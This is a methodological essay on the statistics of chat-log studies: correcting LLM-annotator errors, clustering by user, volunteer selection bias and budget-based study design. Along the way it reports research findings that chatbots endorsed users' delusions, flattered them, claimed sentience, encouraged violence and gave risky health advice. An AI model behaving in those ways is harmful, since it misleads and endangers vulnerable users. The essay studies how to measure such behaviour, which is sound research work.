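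The humans agreed well with each other on encouragement of violence, and they rejected seven of ten messages that the AI had flagged for it. At that rate, about 54 of the 179 messages flagged in the logs would be real cases. The finding that chatbots encouraged violence after a third of violent messages depends on the same labels. The labels may be more accurate for those replies, since real encouragement is probably more common right after a violent message.

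Ten flagged messages are too few to measure precision (the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly) for any one code. For users' violent thoughts, precision was 80% in the sample but 62% when the researchers checked every flagged message.

The 280 randomly chosen messages show the annotator's performance on typical material better than the full set of 560 does. The annotator flagged 49 of the 280, humans flagged 25, and both flagged 19. Its precision (the share of its flags that humans agreed with) was therefore 19/49, or 0.39, and its recall (the share of human-flagged messages that it also flagged) was 19/25, or 0.76. Recall in the full set was 0.96, which is misleadingly high because the team had deliberately added messages that the annotator had already flagged.

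### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know how often an annotator errs, we can work backward from the share of messages it flags to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation for language models. Let θ be the true rate. Sensitivity, Se, is another name for recall, and specificity, Sp, is the share of negative messages that the annotator correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share p consists of real cases that it catches and negative messages that it flags by mistake:

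p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp), and therefore

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the random sample, the apparent rate p is 49/280 = 17.5%, Se is 0.76 and Sp is 225/255 = 0.882. The corrected rate is 0.0574/0.642 = 8.9%, about half the apparent rate. It equals the rate from the human labels, 25/280, because the error rates come from the same messages. The formula is useful when researchers apply these error rates to messages that no human has checked.

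The 8.9% figure combines all 28 codes, so it illustrates the method but doesn't correct any single published rate. For example, the annotator was unusually accurate on chatbots' romantic messages, and applying the pooled error rates to that code would turn the user average of 9.1% into about −4%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also give the variance of the corrected rate:

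[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of messages the annotator labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negative and positive messages in the human check. Only the first term shrinks as the logs grow. With the error rates above and a human check of 255 negative and 25 positive messages, the margin of error can't fall below 6.1 points, even with unlimited messages. For 391,562 messages, the usual formula without the correction gives a margin of about 0.1 points around 17.5%.

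The correction can also fail. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when Se + Sp is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. If the annotator flags nothing, there is nothing to correct, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) found in part of its data on AI agents that handle transactions. The same paper warns that a sensitivity measured per message can't correct a rate per conversation or the share of users affected.

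### When the annotator's accuracy differs by user

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same wherever researchers apply it. Suppose user D writes fiction with a chatbot and user E asks it about work. Each receives 10,000 replies, 10% of which show the behavior. The annotator finds the same share of real cases in both logs, but it wrongly flags 30% of D's other replies and only 1% of E's.

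| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Corrected with the average error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User D | 10% | 80% | 70% | 35.0% | 30.2% |
| User E | 10% | 80% | 99% | 8.9% | −10.2% |
| Both | 10% | 80% | 84.5% | 21.95% | 10.0% |

The correction gives the right answer for the two logs together, but only because the average error rates reflect both users equally. It is badly wrong for each user alone. The corrected rate for both logs would have been 26.5% if all the hand-checked messages had come from E's log, and −16.1% if they had all come from D's. The average error rates don't apply to other people either. In a population where one user in ten writes fiction like D and the rest are like E, the corrected rate would be −6.2%.

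The two users also appear to differ by 26 points even though their true rates are identical. An intraclass correlation or hierarchical model based on these labels would count that gap as a difference in the chatbot's behavior. Annotator errors like these could account for some of the variation between the 19 users in Mehta and colleagues' delusion model.

Correcting each user separately solves this in principle, but it requires many hand labels per user. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to two groups, with 48 checked items each, and got an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for the difference between them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected rates separately for each product catalog. For one catalog, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

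### How precise is the validation itself?

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and messages from one user don't provide independent evidence about them. To study this, Anglin simulated 2,000 people who had each written 60 texts. The probability that a classifier would label a text correctly varied from person to person, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Anglin repeatedly sampled between 5 and 50 people and checked how often various 95% intervals contained the true accuracy.

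With about 30 texts per person, a standard interval that treated the texts as independent contained it only about 65% of the time. Anglin's adjusted interval takes three steps:

1. Divide the number of texts by the design effect.
2. Multiply the result by (1.96/t)², where t is the critical value for the number of people minus one.
3. Put this reduced number into an interval suited to high percentages, such as the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two imaginary correct labels and two incorrect ones.

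With 20 people, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time, but it was also much wider. For 400 texts and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.0 points if the texts are independent. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the margin is 4.3 points with ten texts from each of 40 people and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight. In the last case, the design effect reduces the effective sample size from 400 texts to 68, and the critical value for eight people reduces it further to 47.

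The cluster bootstrap did worse: its intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people and 30 texts each. A hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then texts within each person, produced intervals that contained the true value 94.7% of the time with 20 people, after Anglin added one imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect label.

For recall, only the real cases count toward the sample size. The 19-user study measured its recall of 76% on 25 messages, so the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 89% even if those messages are independent. The paper doesn't report how many users they came from. If they came from five users with five messages each, and the intraclass correlation were 0.1, the interval would run from 42% to 93%. Anglin doesn't give typical correlations for real texts, so researchers have to estimate the correlation from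 their own checks.

### Asking the same annotator again

The AI annotator in the 19-user study labeled each message once, at a setting that lets its answers vary from run to run. Repeating the labeling and taking a majority vote would reduce this random variation, but it wouldn't correct the labels when the model misreads a private vocabulary every time. As discussed earlier, ten ratings of an item by one model can provide less information than two independent ratings.

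Repeated ratings can make an annotator look more accurate than it is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested a common statistical model that estimates error rates from repeated ratings, without human labels. The model assumes that repeated ratings of an item are independent given the correct answer, so it treats consistency as evidence of accuracy. Across 42 combinations of language model, prompt and question set, the statistical model always underestimated the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, typically by 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false positive rate contained the rate calculated from human labels.

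A beta-binomial version that allows for correlated ratings did much better. About 90% of those intervals were correct on one question set, but only 57% were on the harder one. In a simulation with a true rate of 30% and an intraclass correlation of 0.9, every method based on ten ratings, including this one, overestimated the rate by about eight percentage points, as did a single rating. In such cases, a few human labels help more than many further ratings by the same model.

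### Combining human and AI labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels from a random part of the data to correct the AI labels on the rest. Its tuned version, PPI++, estimates the rate as

human rate in the checked sample + λ × (AI rate in all messages − AI rate in the checked sample).

The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the AI's labels. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The better the AI's labels predict the human ones, the closer λ should be to 1.

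The table compares the methods using the 280 random messages from the 19-user study. We again pool all codes and treat the messages as independent, and we assume that the annotator has also labeled a practically unlimited number of other messages.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (0.36) | 1.5 |
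| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 |

Relying fully on this annotator would be worse than ignoring it. With the best λ, its labels on all the other messages add about as much precision as 85 more human labels. The gain would be larger for codes that it labels well, such as romantic interest. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the least precise because it uses the human labels only to measure error rates, not to estimate the true rate directly. Lee and colleagues likewise found that on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, none of seven AI judges would give more precise estimates than human labels alone, although one judge did on an easier test.

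Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the checked messages have a different true rate from the rest, as long as the annotator's error rates are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference needs a checked sample that represents the messages under study, but it requires no assumption about the annotator's errors. Prediction-powered inference is usually safer for chat logs, because researchers can draw a random sample from the same logs, whereas error rates may well differ between users.

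The standard version of prediction-powered inference treats messages as independent. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) tested it on television news, where a face recognition system identified politicians on screen, and the method's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The paper's own version adds up the deviations within each cluster (here, each user) before calculating the variance, and its intervals can reach the full 95%. It also works when the same user has both checked and unchecked messages, as is normal in transcript research. But its theory assumes many clusters, so with 19 users its intervals would probably be too narrow.

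### Drawing the sample and calculating the final interval

A random sample of messages draws more from longer logs. Of 280 random messages from the 19 users, about 87 would come from user 1 and only two or three from the five shortest logs combined. To estimate a rate averaged over users, it is better to draw the same number of random messages, such as 100, from every log. People should label them without seeing the AI annotator's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the AI's answer, which can bias human labels toward it.

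A random sample of 100 messages will usually contain no cases of a rare behavior, so researchers need to check extra messages. They can check a larger share of flagged messages and of those that scored just below the cutoff, then weight each message by the inverse of its chance of selection. They also need to check some unflagged messages to find missed cases. The researchers' check of every message flagged for suicidal thoughts removed false positives but couldn't reveal missed cases. The annotator left about 180,800 user messages unflagged. Even if a check of 1,000 of these found no suicidal thoughts, the rest could still contain up to about 540 such messages.

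With a random sample from every log, the final interval is simple to calculate:

1. For each user, take the share of messages that the annotator flagged in the whole log.
2. Add the human rate minus the annotator's rate in that user's checked sample.
3. Average the corrected rates and calculate a t interval from their spread, as if they were ordinary user rates.

The spread of the corrected rates already includes differences between users, variation in the annotator's error rates, and chance in which messages people checked. A user's corrected rate can be negative, and researchers should not round it up to zero, because that would bias the average upward.

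If the 19 users' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, perfect labels would give a margin of error of 4.8 points. With the error rates from the random sample, checking 100 messages per user would give a margin of about 5.1 points, and checking 15 per user would give 6.5.

For other statistics, researchers can repeat the correction inside a bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, using a language model to compare their comments. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from 164 checked pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. They note that this assumes the error rates are the same for all pairs. With chat logs, resampling each user together with that user's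 hand-checked messages would let the error rates vary between rounds as they do between people. With 19 users, the intervals would still tend to be too narrow.

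## What can a few volunteers' logs show about everyone else?

An interval calculated from 19 users' logs can account for logs of different sizes and labeling errors and still be wrong about chatbot users in general. Because the calculation uses only what happened to those 19 people, it can't account for how other users differ from them or how the same 19 would have fared with another chatbot.

Volunteers' logs may not represent other people's for two separate reasons. First, people's reasons for joining a study may be connected with the behavior it measures. Second, each volunteer's logs reflect a particular model version, period, set of topics and settings, such as whether ChatGPT's memory is on. Collecting more messages from the same people solves neither problem. Recruiting more people through the same channels doesn't solve the first, but it can help with the second if the new users use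 different models in different circumstances.

### Choosing people because they were harmed

Moore and colleagues selected on the outcome by looking for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, then dropping logs without delusions. The remaining logs can show what users and chatbots wrote during delusional episodes, but not how common such episodes are. The researchers could have received the same 19 logs whether one chatbot user in a thousand has an episode or one in a million.

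It is also hard to tell from these logs which chatbot behaviors are warning signs. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 users have a delusional episode, and that the chatbot calls all 100 users' ideas groundbreaking. The risk for a user who sees this behavior depends on how many of the other 99,900 users see it too, which the 100 users' logs don't show.

| Share of unharmed users who see the behavior | All users who see it | Share of these who have an episode |
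|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20,080 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1,099 | 9.1% |

Seeing the behavior doesn't help identify who is at risk if everyone sees it, but it multiplies the risk by 91 if only 1% of unharmed users see it. Researchers who have only the harmed users' logs couldn't distinguish these two cases.

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

P(episode | behavior) = P(behavior | episode) × P(episode) / P(behavior).

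The 19-user study has data on only one of the three terms on the right, P(behavior | episode). All 19 users received praise, for example, but nearly all other users may receive it too. Moore and colleagues warn that several of their codes describe behaviors that also occur in ordinary chats, so researchers can't use the codes to recognize a delusional log.

Even the estimate of P(behavior | episode) may be too high. The call for volunteers mentioned chatbots causing harm, which probably attracted people who blamed the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people had delusional episodes, and the chatbot endorsed the delusion for 500 of them. If 4% of those 500 volunteer and 1% of the others do, the study gets 20 people whose chatbot endorsed the delusion and five whose chatbot did not. The rate among volunteers is then 80%, although the true rate is 50%. Referrals from journalists could have a similar effect,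 because a chatbot that urges someone on makes a better story.

The nine people Yang and colleagues interviewed also identified themselves as having been through a delusional spiral, so the interviews have the same limitation. They do, however, cover consequences that a chat log may not mention, such as lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

### What a comparison group would add

Logs from users who had no delusional episode would show how common each behavior is among them. Comparing these users with the harmed users would be a case-control study. For example, 18 of the 19 harmed users received at least five messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. If 10 of 19 comparison users did too, the odds would be 18 to 1 in one group and 10 to 9 in the other, giving an odds ratio of 18 / (10/9) = 16.2. For a rare outcome, the odds ratio is close to the ratio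 of the risks, so users who received that many such messages would be about 16 times as likely to have an episode as users who did not. Researchers could calculate this without knowing how common episodes are. With so few people, however, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 150.

The comparison users should have talked to the same models in the same months. Whether their logs should also be the same length is harder to decide. If the harmed users have much longer logs, any behavior has more chances to appear in them. But if claims of sentience keep people chatting, matching the groups on length would hide part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

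Simulations allow closely matched comparisons. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a language model plays invented people in 16-turn conversations with a chatbot. Each persona has two versions, one with delusions and one with the same level of distress but no delusions, so differences in the chatbot's replies can be attributed to the delusional content. Two raters with clinical training checked a sample of the simulated messages. This design measures how chatbots respond to delusions, but not whether those responses make real people's delusions worse.

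### The case for studying a few people closely

Psychologists have long learned from very few people. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that Gustav Fechner worked largely the same way on his law relating the strength of a sensation to the stimulus. Both laws have held up for more than a century. Vision scientists still publish experiments with two or three observers who each complete a very large number of trials. Smith and Little regard each observer as a complete experiment, and so a study with three observers as three replications.

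They also argue that averages can hide what happens to individuals. If people learn a task suddenly but at different moments, the average learning curve rises smoothly even though no individual's does. Likewise, the share of delusional messages, averaged over 19 users, could climb gradually even if every user's delusion began abruptly. Researchers would have to look at the individual logs to tell whether it did.

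Smith and Little say this approach works well when measurement is precise, theories make exact predictions and experiments are tightly controlled. Vision scientists, for instance, train their observers and adjust the stimuli to each person's sensitivity. Chat logs meet few of these conditions. Users choose their own topics, their lives change during the logging period, and an LLM annotator labels the messages with only moderate accuracy. Smith and Little also accept that studying how people differ across a population requires larger samples.

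Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, offer a way to get from individual results to a population. Researchers test for an effect separately in each person and count the positive results. Let α be the test's false positive rate and γ the share of the population in whom the test would correctly find an effect. If k out of n people test positive, the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 1 gives

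estimated γ = (k/n − α) / (1 − α).

Suppose researchers test in each of 19 logs whether the chatbot becomes more likely to claim sentience after the user expresses romantic interest. They use a 5% false positive rate, and 14 tests are positive. The estimate of γ is (0.737 − 0.05)/0.95 = 72%. If all values of γ are equally plausible beforehand, the 96% interval (the level Ince and colleagues use) runs from 49% to 89%.

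This method can find effects that an average misses. In one simulation, the average effect across the population was zero, but 32 of 50 people showed a significant effect, some in each direction. The estimated prevalence was 62%, with an interval from 47% to 76%. Claims of sentience might similarly attract some users and put others off.

Ince and colleagues overstate the evidence from very small groups. They give a p-value of 0.0012 for two positive results among five people, but that is the probability of three or more false positives. The correct p-value is the probability of two or more, which is 0.023.

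The method also requires a test that has the stated false positive rate in every log, which means accounting for the similarity between neighboring messages. The test can miss real effects in short logs, so γ is the share of people with a *detectable* effect. The 72% would apply only to people who would enter a study in the same way as the 19 volunteers.

The same approach can compare two groups. In another simulation, 45 of 60 people in one group and 11 of 40 in the other tested positive. The estimated difference in prevalence was 49 percentage points, with an interval from 29 to 67. A study could report the difference between harmed and unharmed users in the same way.

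### Claims that go beyond the sample

In "The generalizability crisis" (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that researchers' conclusions are often much broader than their statistics justify. A typical analysis treats the participants as a sample from a larger population, but doesn't account for how the results might vary with a different task or video. One of his examples was the claim that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognizing it. Many laboratories had repeated the original experiment with the same video of a robbery. More participants would make the result for that video more precise, but the effect could still differ with another video.

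Model versions raise the same problem in chat research. Suppose users' rates of some behavior have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the average rates of different model versions have a standard deviation of 15. If G users each talk to one of V versions, with equal numbers per version, the average rate has a variance of

20²/G + 15²/V.

With 19 users and one version, the margin of error for chatbots in general is about 31 points. Leaving out the second term, which accounts for differences between versions, would give about 9 points. With 1,000 users and one version, the margin is still 29 points. Researchers with data from only one version can't estimate the 15 in this formula, so they can't calculate the wider margin from their own data.

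In *There is no generalizability crisis*, Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) reject Yarkoni's diagnosis, arguing that nobody can define the full set of tasks and measures that could represent a psychological concept. This objection is weaker for chatbots already in use, whose main versions researchers can list and test, and stronger for future models, which nobody can sample. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) agrees that the problem deserves attention but considers Yarkoni too pessimistic. It recommends gradual improvements and combining the results of many studies.

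Which side is right depends on the claim. A few long logs can be good evidence for a claim about a process, such as "safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer", if the effect appears in nearly every log and with several models. Yarkoni's criticism applies to a claim such as "chatbots encourage violence in a third of cases", which covers all users, models and situations. The evidence for that figure is 82 messages from people who had delusions, and most of the messages may come from just two of those people.

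### When the user and the model change together

Mehta and colleagues count ten users who talked mostly to GPT-4o, one who talked mostly to GPT-5 and eight whose model is unknown. For the ten GPT-4o users, that model accounts for 67% to 96% of the messages with a known model. The study's rates therefore mostly describe GPT-4o with this kind of user, and they could be too high or too low for current models. GPT-4o also changed over time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to it because the new version was too flattering.

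With a single GPT-5 user, the data can't separate the effects of the person from those of the model. This can also happen in much larger collections. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a language model to rate the safety of ChatGPT's health advice to 1,252 people. The share of high-risk conversations rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries studied, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.

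The newer models may have given worse advice, but they were also used in later conversations, when people may have asked harder questions. Each conversation receives the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations could also raise the rate even if individual replies became no more dangerous.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) avoids this by giving every chatbot the same simulated users. It measured concerning behavior in conversations about mental health, and newer versions generally showed less of it, except for Grok. The differences between chatbots also depended on how vulnerable the simulated user was, so a ranking based on one kind of user may not hold for another.

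### Replaying the conversations on newer models

Researchers can also give newer models the messages that real people wrote. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 of the 19 users. For each user message in an excerpt, a model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. Later tests also used the original conversation, so the new reply did not affect them. Another language model checked the replies for 16 behaviors.

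| Type of behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Affectionate or romantic | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

When GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were given the same user messages from the original chats, the rate of delusional behavior was 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This comparison is fairer than one between GPT-5.4 and the original replies, which shows a drop of 71 percentage points. About half of that drop also appears when GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answers the messages again. Moore, Mock and colleagues expected this because they had picked excerpts in which the harmful behavior occurred. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and choosing excerpts this way favors attempts that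 turned out badly. Some of the gap between the original replies and GPT-4o's new ones may also come from system prompts and memories that the original chatbots had but the replay lacked.

Newer models weren't always better. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a delusional rate of 32.3%, well below GPT-4o's, while Grok 4.20 reached about 70%. Since every model answered the same messages, differences between users can't explain these results. Users contributed between 3 and 99 excerpts each, but the main comparisons between model sizes and generations kept the same direction when the researchers left out any one user.

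The replayed rates still don't predict how often a newer model would behave this way in everyday use. All the excerpts come from people who had delusions, and a conversation with a newer model might never have reached the same point. The short excerpts may also make models look safer than they are. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The test also used the programming interface instead of the chat app, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences in how the same model behaved in the two.

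### What companies can measure

AI companies have broad samples of their own users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

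| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action out of line with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% |

The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, including some in which Claude confirmed a delusion and others in which it made up information. Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way.

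If the conversations were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of Claude.ai conversations that were severe that week is about 0.072% to 0.081%. This interval doesn't apply to the share of users affected, because Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by user. Suppose every user had ten conversations that week. Then 0.76% of users were affected if each of them had one severe conversation, but 0.076% if all ten were severe. OpenAI's weekly figures do include shares of users.

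Counting conversations also gives a single question the same weight as a conversation that goes on for days. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed stories of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, so severe cases probably account for more than 0.076% of messages.

Labeling errors matter more than sampling error at rates this low. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but this measure counts a "severe" rating as agreement even when the human chose "moderate". If the AI wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. In a test, the filter also removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers advise against treating their figures as precise.

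To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain all of the increase. But different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Even with this many conversations, the researchers couldn't separate a change in the model from a change in its users, and they don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

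A large public collection isn't necessarily representative. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations from links that users had shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, whose users shared their logs in exchange for free access to a chatbot. People may be less likely to publish their more offensive chats. Most of the conversations in *SHARECHAT* also have no user identifier, so researchers can't calculate rates per user.

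### Complete histories from many people

The health study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella has long individual records from a fairly large number of people, whom the researchers did not recruit because of harm. Between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country, and between 52% and 62% of users had at least one high-risk conversation.

The researchers then rated the same replies with a profile of the user drawn from their earlier conversations. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has previously mentioned an eating disorder. The share of replies rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Anthropic's study could not have detected this because it examined each conversation separately.

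These users aren't representative of their countries, since they were all crowdworkers willing to sell their chat histories. The ratings also measure risk, not actual harm. But unlike the 19-user study, the collection can show what ordinary paid volunteers' logs look like.

A collection of this size is still too small for studying rare events. If one user in 1,000 had a delusional episode, researchers would expect only one or two cases among 1,252 people, and there would be a 29% chance of finding none. To study many such episodes in detail, they would have to seek out people who had experienced one.

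## How should the next study be designed and reported?

With a fixed budget, researchers can recruit more users or label more messages from each one. The best split depends on how much it costs to recruit a user and label a message, and on how much users differ.

### Splitting a budget between users and messages

Suppose researchers draw G users at random and label m random messages from each log. Averaging the variance of one user's rate, given earlier, over G users gives the variance of the user-average rate:

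σ² × [ρ/G + (1 − ρ)/(Gm)],

where σ² is the variance of a single yes/no label. As before, only more users can reduce ρ/G. The other term reflects chance in which messages the researchers drew. At ρ = 0.1, it is already the smaller of the two once m exceeds nine.

Miller describes the same limit for AI tests, where questions take the place of users and repeated answers that of messages. In one of his examples, asking each question twice lowers the variance by a third and asking it four times lowers it by half, but no number of repeats can lower it by more than two thirds.

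Now let c be the cost of adding a user, including recruitment, payment and cleaning the log, and let s be the cost of labeling one message. A budget B pays for B/(c + sm) users. Putting this number in place of G gives a variance of

(σ²/B) × (c + sm) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m: ρsm, which grows with m, and (1 − ρ)c/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of messages per user is

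m = √( (c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021) gives this formula for medical studies that measure each patient several times. The formula doesn't include the budget, so a larger grant should pay for more users rather than more messages from each.

Suppose adding a user costs $200, labeling a message costs $0.01 and ρ is 0.1. Then m = √(20,000 × 9), or about 424 messages per user. The table shows what $10,000 would buy at these invented prices.

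| Messages per user | Users | Messages labeled | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 490 | 258 |
| 100 | 49 | 4,900 | 450 |
| 424 | 48 | 20,352 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 47,000 | 466 |
| 5,000 | 40 | 200,000 | 399 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 500,000 | 250 |

Ten messages from each of 49 users give a slightly more precise estimate than 20,000 from each of 25. Researchers don't need to find the exact best number of messages per user, because at these prices 1,000 gives a variance within about 3% of the lowest possible for any ρ between 0.01 and 0.3. If people labeled the messages at $1 each, the best number would fall to 42 per user.

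The 19-user study could have labeled 424 messages from each log (and all 125 from the shortest), or about 2% of the 391,562 messages. At ρ = 0.1, this would have reduced the effective sample size for the user-average rate only from 189 to 186. At a cent per label, it would have saved about $3,800, enough to pay for 18 more users and raise the effective sample size to about 360.

The formula assumes that the users are a random sample, that they all cost the same, and that the labels are correct. It also assumes that any two labeled messages from the same user are equally correlated. This is roughly true of random messages scattered over hundreds of conversations, but not of a log with only one conversation. A'Hern cautions that 40 subjects may be too few to represent a varied population, even if many measurements make the estimate precise.

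### When to read whole logs

A sample of 424 messages has only a 4% chance of containing a behavior that occurs independently once in 10,000 messages. To find behaviors this rare, researchers need to search the whole log. This is often practical because a chat export already contains the full history, so the extra work is mainly labeling.

How thorough the labeling must be depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. A search for such incidents should above all avoid missing any, because people can easily check the few it finds. A study that estimates how a behavior relates to an outcome must limit both missed cases and false alarms.

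Kaur calculates when finding one harmful answer in a test is stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose researchers use 520 independent prompts to distinguish between two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is above about 1 in 750, finding no harmful answers is stronger evidence. Below that, finding one is stronger, because a test with no harmful answers would be likely under both rates.

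Researchers also need whole logs to study how conversations develop. Sampling messages at random loses the order in which a user and a chatbot influenced each other, and reading only the start or end of a log can miss the most intense period. In the 19-user study, user 2's longest conversation came 1.5% of the way through their conversation history, and user 11's came 84% of the way through.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend reading some transcripts in full and sampling across different lengths. They also suggest oversampling rare but important categories, such as mental health crises. Rates from such a sample then need weighting, as they do with extra label checks.

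### How many users are enough?

For the user-average rate, the number of users depends on the margin of error E and on the standard deviation τ of users' own rates:

G = (1.96 × τ / E)².

With a standard deviation of 20 points, a margin of error of 5 points requires (1.96 × 20/5)² = 61.5, or 62 users. Using the t distribution's critical value instead of 1.96 raises this to 64. The same method gives 18 users for a margin of 10 points and 249 for 2.5 points. Estimating the share of users affected to within 10 points takes about 96 users when that share is near 50%, because each user counts only as affected or unaffected.

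These numbers assume very long logs, so they are minimums that extra messages can't lower. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) describes the same kind of minimum for trials. In its example, a trial that measures 40 students in each of 30 schools, with an ICC of 0.05, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.278 standard deviations. By the paper's formula, a trial with 20 schools could not reach an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even with unlimited students.

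The standard deviation is usually unknown before the study. A pilot with ten users might estimate it at 20 points, but the 95% interval would run from about 14 to 37. The number of users needed for a 5-point margin of error could therefore be from about 30 to 200.

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* deals with this uncertainty by planning for the largest plausible values of the ICC and the variances. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that a cautious ICC can make a trial unnecessarily large. One alternative they mention is an internal pilot, in which researchers estimate the variation from the first participants and then adjust the sample size. This suits chat-log studies well because researchers can label each log as it arrives instead of waiting months for an outcome.

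### Leaving out one user at a time

Even a well-planned study may end up with one user who dominates a result. Leave-one-user-out analysis checks for this:

1. Calculate the result with all users.
2. Remove one user, with all of that person's messages, and repeat the entire analysis.
3. Put the user back and do the same for everyone else.
4. Compare the results, and note whether any single removal would change the conclusion.

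The table applies this to six invented users with 100,000 messages between them. With all six included, the pooled rate is 21.7% and the user-average rate is 10.0%.

| User | Messages | Own rate | Pooled rate without this user | User-average rate without this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50,000 | 40% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Q | 10,000 | 5% | 23.6% | 11.0% |
| R | 10,000 | 3% | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| S | 5,000 | 6% | 22.5% | 10.8% |
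| T | 5,000 | 4% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| U | 20,000 | 2% | 26.6% | 11.6% |

A headline that the behavior occurs in "more than one in five messages" would be correct for these logs, but only because of user P. Giving every user equal weight reduces P's influence but doesn't remove it.

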